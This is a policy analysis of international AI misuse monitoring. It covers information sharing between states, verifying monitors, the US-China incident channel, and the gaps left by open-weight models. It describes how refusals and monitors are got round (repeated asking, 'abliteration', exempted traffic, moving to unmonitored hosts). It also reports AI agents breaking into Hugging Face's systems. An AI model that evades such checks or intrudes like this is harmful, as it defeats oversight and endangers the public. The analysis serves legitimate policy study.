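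| Proof that a monitor is running | Data centres send signed attestations or admit inspectors | Inspectors steal model weights or learn about military computing |
| Direct access to content | A foreign agency searches exchanges on another country's servers | Espionage without limit |

A country gives up little by sharing test sets because it keeps its own results. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks with China to lead to something similar, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides could exchange many of the questions that a monitor should catch, but they should keep the marking schemes to themselves, since a list of the points a good answer must contain would partly serve as instructions for misuse.

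Counts of flags are almost as easy to share but hard to compare, because a country whose monitors cover broader categories will report more flags even if it has no more misuse. A government embarrassed by a high count could also lower it by raising the threshold for flagging.

Technical indicators are probably the most useful thing for states to share about cyberattacks. A malware fingerprint lets another country's providers find the same attacker without learning anything about ordinary users. Biology has fewer such indicators. Providers can compare a DNA sequence with those of known pathogens, but they can't match a suspicious line of questioning in the same way.

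Reports on named suspects are much riskier because most flags are probably wrong. A government that sent every flag abroad could give a foreign security service the names of many innocent virologists and security researchers, whom that service might want to recruit. States could also abuse the reports for political ends. Interpol's constitution bars it from political cases, but Interpol kept China's notice against the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa in its system for years before deleting it in 2018.

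Proving to other states that a monitor is running reveals less about individuals than sharing a report that names a suspect. But it intrudes more on sovereignty, because it gives foreigners an ongoing right to check a country's data centres, whereas a government can refuse a request about a single suspect.

Direct access is realistic only between close allies. Britain's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States lets British authorities send orders for data directly to American companies in serious criminal cases, but they may not target Americans. Even these two governments quarrelled in 2025, after Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.

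### Four working precedents

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement was fairly easy to reach because the members were few and all American, and each benefits from hearing about new jailbreaks early. But the agreement is voluntary, outsiders can't tell how much the members share, and no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum.

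Financial intelligence units are a better model for governments. Banks send reports of suspicious transactions to a national unit, which analyses them and decides what to pass to the police. At least about 170 of these units exchange information through the Egmont Group, founded in 1995. A unit can refuse a request, and the recipient needs the sender's consent before using the information for another purpose. A national unit for AI misuse could work the same way. Its staff would review flags at home and send abroad only the few they found credible.

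The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Countries that ignore AI misuse face no comparable penalty, so an AI version of the financial system would lack this pressure. China joined the task force in 2007, but its intelligence unit long remained outside the Egmont Group, so even the mature financial system has had a gap in its links with China, where an AI agreement would need them most.

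Financial reporting also suffers from false alarms and abuse. Europol found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports in the EU. In 2020, Serbia's unit asked banks for the records of dozens of civil society groups and individuals, including journalists. The Egmont Group has some power over its members. It suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017, partly over concerns about leaks, and readmitted it the next year after Nigeria passed a law making the unit more independent.

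Child-protection reports cross borders on a much larger scale. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes American companies' reports to police in more than 100 countries. This works because the biggest platforms are American, US law sends their reports to the center, and nearly every country bans child sexual abuse images. Even so, German federal police received roughly 200,000 such tips in 2024 and found that close to half involved nothing criminal under German law, and that share would probably be higher for reports about weapons.

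The closest thing to a global rule is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Agreement was possible partly because the Council's permanent members, all nuclear powers, didn't have to give up any of their own weapons.

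Governments can neglect the resolution with few consequences. A committee collects national reports and arranges help for states that want it, but it can't inspect or punish anyone. A few states have never reported, and many have weak controls on biological materials. The resolution also leaves out cyberattacks and radiological weapons. Still, a government could argue that its duty to keep the weapons the resolution does cover from private groups extends to chatbots that might help build them. An agreement on monitoring could then build on a duty that most states have already accepted in principle.

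### Checking a monitor in another country

If states promised each other to run monitors, they would want to know whether the others kept the promise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the general problem of verifying AI rules into four parts. For a monitor, inspectors would have to establish that:

- the recorded answers came from the declared model, with the monitor switched on;
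- the monitor meets the agreed standard;
- the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres;
- nobody is running the model in a hidden data centre.

Auditors can already test the monitor itself if the provider cooperates. For the rest, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
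| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, and inspectors check declared work against it | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
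| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect states could evade the first three layers until researchers solve many technical problems. They also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any verification mechanism that could also shut chips down.

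These proposals cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. That suits a rule that developers must test a new model for weapons risks before releasing it widely, but it suits misuse monitoring poorly because a small weapons team needs few chips. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the remaining 100 chips are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they may be plenty to run one for a laboratory.

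Random checks have the same limitation. Inspectors who rechecked 10,000 exchanges would almost certainly catch an operator that exempted one in 1,000 from the monitor. But suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and exempts only a government team that sends 100. Rechecking 10,000 of that day's exchanges would give inspectors about a 1% chance of noticing, even if the operator gave them a complete record to sample from.

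Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider monitoring inference critical to many possible agreements but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. One approach they find promising is to secure a model's weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, and watch that building closely. This can't work for open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Secure enclaves could let two countries evaluate a model without exposing each other's secrets, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

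Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about low-tech methods. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Developers might also train models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement, although a state that held the weights could presumably undo that training. Scher and Thiergart think such refusals are probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research.

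Ansari is less optimistic. He found none of the twenty mechanisms he surveyed adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses, including output filtering, account identification and regional limits on where a model runs. Commercial use doesn't show that a mechanism would satisfy an inspector. Ansari rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or operator. He judged output filtering, the mechanism closest to a misuse monitor, adequate against two of the twelve, partly adequate against five and inadequate against the other five.

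His ratings for attestation may be slightly out of date, because he used vendor documents from May 2026, before OpenAI began testing Private Inference. Wider use of enclaves would help a cooperative company prove that its monitor is on, but it would do little about a government that runs a second copy elsewhere.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced models, have agreed to much less than inspections. After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost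 identical except that the US government calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

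Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reported that officials had discussed misuse in the form of cyberattacks by non-state actors, as well as AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways. But the channel is meant for serious incidents, and a flagged question about a pathogen would hardly count as one.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. China is further along with the first step because its providers already have to report users' illegal activity. The US government could therefore have less to report than China's, or learn about an incident from the news.

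Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks. The distinction matters to governments because reporting an accident means admitting a mistake, while reporting an attack from their own territory may mean explaining why they didn't stop the attackers.

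By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

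Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The main result that American officials announced was on military AI, where Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

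Bessent also made it harder for the channel to work by claiming that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Anthropic's threat reports contradict this, since they describe multiple attackers using Claude. If Washington believed the claim, it would expect warnings only from Beijing and see little reason to send any.

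### Country bans and domestic AI

Providers have been cutting off users in rival countries. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its developer interface in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Distrust has grown since then. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

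A country ban can keep a capable model away from a hostile weapons programme, at least for a while, but the provider also loses information. A determined user can buy access through a reseller, leaving the provider with a false name and location, or switch to a model whose provider shares nothing with the US government. The ban also makes reciprocity harder, because an American company with no lawful customers in China has little information about people there to share with the Chinese government.

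Governments outside the United States and China are trying to depend less on both. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. France has promoted its own developer, Mistral, and India subsidises domestically trained models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI, which they can run themselves.

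Domestic AI would settle many of the legal disputes over the Frankfurt hospital's data, since a German provider's reviewer could read flagged material without sending it to California. But every new provider needs a monitor, and small providers have fewer people to watch hacker forums or write weapons-related tests. They would benefit most from shared test sets and indicators. A German ministry might accept these from the US or Chinese government while refusing to let either see any patient's file.

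### Terms of a minimal agreement

A workable agreement would have to start by defining catastrophic misuse. "AI safety" is far too broad, because China's rules for AI providers also cover incitement to subvert state power. For chemical weapons, states can use the lists attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined. Export-control lists cover dangerous pathogens and nuclear equipment. Cyberattacks have no equivalent list, so negotiators could define catastrophic ones by their effects, such as shutting down hospitals or a power grid.

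The agreement would also have to prevent members from using it for censorship or espionage. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, lets states seek electronic evidence about any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish peaceful criticism that severely. An agreement on AI misuse should instead list the offences it covers and let members refuse any request that seems political. Recipients should need the sender's consent to use a report for any other purpose, as they do in the Egmont Group.

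Reciprocity means each side gives the same kind of information it receives. It can't require equal numbers of flags, because a country with more AI users will have more of them. Local review means qualified people in the country that holds a user's exchange with an AI read it before any name leaves that country. The reviewers should be independent of the intelligence services, but outsiders would find this hard to confirm in China and sometimes in the United States.

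Under these conditions, states could begin by sharing common definitions, test questions, counts and technical indicators, and reserve the incident channel for attacks under way. If a suspect had to be named, the reviewing country could send the name to the suspect's home authorities when it judged the danger real and the recipient unlikely to abuse the report. No foreign agency would search anybody's conversations. Rivals share an interest in this limited cooperation because a pathogen released by a terrorist group could kill people in both countries. Such an agreement would also work before the verification technology that Baker and colleagues describe is built, because a recipient can test an indicator for itself.

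Sceptics can point out that the agreement leaves out the most capable attackers, since no government is likely to report its own weapons laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which suggests that an unverified promise may offer little protection. Jailbreak methods that providers share as a warning could also reach the recipient's own hackers.

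Politics may also limit what the United States and China can agree to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the limited results of September's summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

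Civil libertarians also worry that a common standard would lend respectability to governments that already read their citizens' chats. An official in Beijing could defend a broad monitoring programme by saying that Washington had agreed to monitoring. This criticism would be fair if the treaty only required states to monitor. If it also listed the permitted categories, critics could at least point to violations, though they probably couldn't enforce the limits in a Chinese court.

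A minimal agreement would do almost nothing about state weapons programmes, as sceptics say, and its supporters shouldn't present it as arms control. Like Resolution 1540, it is aimed at terrorists and criminals. A warning about a new attack method may be useful against them even if it comes from a government that lies about its own laboratories. Sharing such warnings carries fairly little risk if the first exchanges contain no names and either side can stop at any time. Sharing names between rivals is harder to justify, because the sender can't undo an arrest that follows from a mistaken report.

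## Models and services that monitoring does not reach

Monitoring, whether voluntary or required by treaty, works only if someone other than the user runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where neither the developer nor a government sees the inputs or outputs.

### The same model, downloaded or hosted

A monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the model. A developer can publish one together with the weights, but a user who controls the computer can leave it switched off. The weights themselves contain the tendency to refuse, so removing it takes more work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mentions "abliteration", a technique that edits a model to suppress its refusals. Attackers may not even need it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking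 tasks, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the refusals by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Publishing weights is also irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with hosted models, whose developers can update filters, cut off a user or shut the system down. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, can publish a safer version, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

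If the Munich company rents GLM-5.2 from a hosting company instead, its questions pass through the host's servers. The host can check the input, activations, output and log, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can with their own models. The host may have less reason to do so than they have, because several hosts often serve the same open-weight model and a strict one could lose customers to the others. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, probably the work of Russian military hackers, that got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face. The host could have monitored those requests, but nobody could have if the hackers had run Qwen on their own server.

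Developers could use their licences to require hosts to monitor how their models are used. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they serve its Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could add monitoring to that agreement, but the agreement isn't required for internal use, and a licence would do little to deter someone planning an attack.

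### Services whose operators promise not to look

Some companies sell AI services designed to keep chats private from the company itself, and most of their customers probably have honest reasons to want this. Venice advertises private, uncensored chats and says it stores them only in the user's browser. Proton's assistant, Lumo, encrypts saved chats so that Proton can't open them, but its servers process the text in readable form while the model answers. Confer, from the creator of the messaging app Signal, runs the model in a secure enclave that users can check by attestation. People who test AI models also want this kind of privacy, and *How far behind are open models* notes that several of them use hosts with zero data retention to keep their test questions secret.

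A law could require such services to run a monitor, inside the enclave if necessary. That law would be much harder to apply to a customer who rents an empty enclave and loads an open-weight model into it. The customer chooses all the software, and the cloud company can't see which model is running or what anyone asks it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its general index of ability, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI measured only cyber skills, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with frontier models in May.

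| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the testers used different questions. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which developers can prepare for. Similarly, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test.

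A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable if the best models have just improved sharply. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

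The evidence on biology is older or less direct, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. Closed models are still improving on rarer knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on facts known to only a handful of specialists, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Open-weight models probably have most of the textbook biology that closed models have, and the remaining gap is more likely to be in specialist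 knowledge.

### Do attackers simply move?

Critics of monitoring argue that it burdens honest users while determined attackers go elsewhere. How far this undermines monitoring depends on three quantities:

share of harm prevented = (1 − m) × d + m × (1 − c)

Here *m* is the share of attackers who move to an unmonitored model, and *d* is the share of the rest whom the monitor stops. The third quantity, *c*, is how useful the unmonitored model is to an attacker compared with the monitored one. Suppose half the attackers move, the monitor stops 80% of the others, and the unmonitored model is 70% as useful. Monitoring then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55% of the harm. If every attacker moves, it still prevents 30%. It prevents nothing only if they all move and the other model is just as good. (The numbers are invented, and the formula counts all attackers as equally dangerous. That flatters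 monitoring, because the ablest attackers are the likeliest to move.)

Many attackers seem to use whatever models are readily available. Anthropic keeps finding them on Claude, although it can't count those who never used it or have stopped. Some go to considerable trouble to keep using hosted models. In 2025 Microsoft named members of a group that had used stolen customer keys to make harmful images with OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. The same year the security firm Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model.

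Providers usually lose sight of the people they ban, so much of the evidence on where those people go comes from single cases. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account with the same company. The weapons cell in Yemen had already built a toolkit that runs without Claude. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. These cases show that some attackers carry on, but not what share do. Hosting companies could help by using private matching to count the banned users among their own customers.

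The most capable model at any time is usually a hosted one, which keeps *c* below 1 for the hardest tasks, but an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so some attackers may switch to open-weight models even if nobody monitors them.

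In biology, the gap between closed and open-weight models may be protecting the public from models that can help evade DNA screening. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, and it reliably found a way past a commercial DNA-screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. If an open-weight model reached the same level, anyone could strip out its refusals. If the general lag of four to eight months holds in biology, an open-weight model would reach that level by about February 2027.

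Supporters of monitoring reply that even a few months give defenders time to prepare, and AISI describes the gap in cyber this way. The Firefox result shows that this time helps only if fixes reach users quickly. Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in the same article, thinks people overstate this benefit, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A few months help even less in biology, because new vaccines and laws usually take longer than that.

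Monitoring is probably most effective against people with little technical skill. They have the most to gain from an AI's help and would find it hardest to set up a large model themselves, though unmonitored services make this easier every year. It is least effective against state laboratories. The more attackers move to unmonitored models and services, the harder it is to justify measures that heavily burden honest users, such as having staff read their conversations. Automatic blocking inconveniences most users little and may be worth keeping even if it stops only careless attackers.

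Intrusive monitoring can also drive away honest users. If hospitals and law firms move to models they run themselves, investigators will have less reason to be suspicious of others who do the same.

### Identity checks and records at cloud companies

A downloaded model still needs chips, and most people who want to run a very large one have to rent them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each and need at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the American developer Reflection AI released in November, would fit on four.

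Cloud companies could check who rents their computing power. Ansari describes a proposal to make them verify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify people who open accounts. A related proposal would have them keep records for regulators and enforce the rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

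Identity checks work best for large training runs, which involve few customers and months of computing. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a weapons team renting 18 of them would look like an ordinary start-up to the cloud company. The company would know the customer's name, payment details and hours of use, but often not which model was running. Those records might help police trace an attacker afterwards, and a check at sign-up could turn away someone on a sanctions list, but neither would detect an unknown attacker with a valid passport.

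Identity checks at cloud companies would take some privacy from everyone who rents chips. A dissident who needs to translate documents in secret would have to show identification, and a thief or a government could take the records. An exemption for small rentals would protect such people, but it would gradually let attackers through as well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. At that pace, the checks would delay access to a given level of ability by only about a year.

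Hosts that serve the model themselves can require identity checks for particular subjects, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their own models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes letting anyone ask ordinary questions but requiring a confirmed institutional affiliation for fields such as advanced virology. Third parties would check the affiliation, and could tell the host that a user works at a recognised laboratory without giving her name. This would be more private than sending a passport to the company that also holds her questions.

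### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. This doesn't reduce users' privacy, because nobody has to read their conversations or ask who they are, but it gives scientists a model that knows less about their field.

Filtering the training data seems to work better than trying to make a finished model forget. Many "unlearning" methods hide knowledge without removing it, as Wybitul notes. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data they used to train small models. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Filtering is much less suitable for preventing cyber misuse, because finding a security flaw relies on the same skills as ordinary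 programming.

Not every developer filters training data for this purpose. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training material, and that future filtering will target individual harms. The company judged the release acceptable partly because Beam did not materially expand the threat beyond that of comparable open-weight models. This test of marginal risk is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one published, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without anyone having to justify the total.

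*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, suggests dividing capabilities by risk. Developers would try to stop their models from helping anyone evade DNA screening, while verified researchers could get help with designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots. A company could publish a filtered model and keep a less filtered one on its own servers for those researchers.

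### Materials, laboratories and other countries

Controls on pathogens, laboratory equipment and DNA orders work whichever model an attacker used. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains that few people used to be capable of misusing dangerous pathogens because they were hard to obtain and hard to learn to handle. If AI supplies more of the expertise, access to materials becomes a more important barrier. These controls require scientists to disclose some of their work to suppliers and licensing offices, though private matching can keep the contents of DNA orders hidden. They don't affect the general public, who don't order pathogens. They also have no equivalent for cyberattacks, which don't require comparable materials.

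Filtering depends most on other countries, because a single unfiltered release anywhere is available everywhere. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are all Chinese, so American rules alone would not cover some of the strongest open-weight models. Even within the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk doesn't seem to cover open models, according to The Next Web. Identity checks need agreement among the countries with large data centres, or customers will rent in countries that don't require them. A country can license its own laboratories on its own, but it still needs its neighbours to do the same, since a pathogen released abroad can spread across its borders. Governments and companies can patch their own software without any international agreement.
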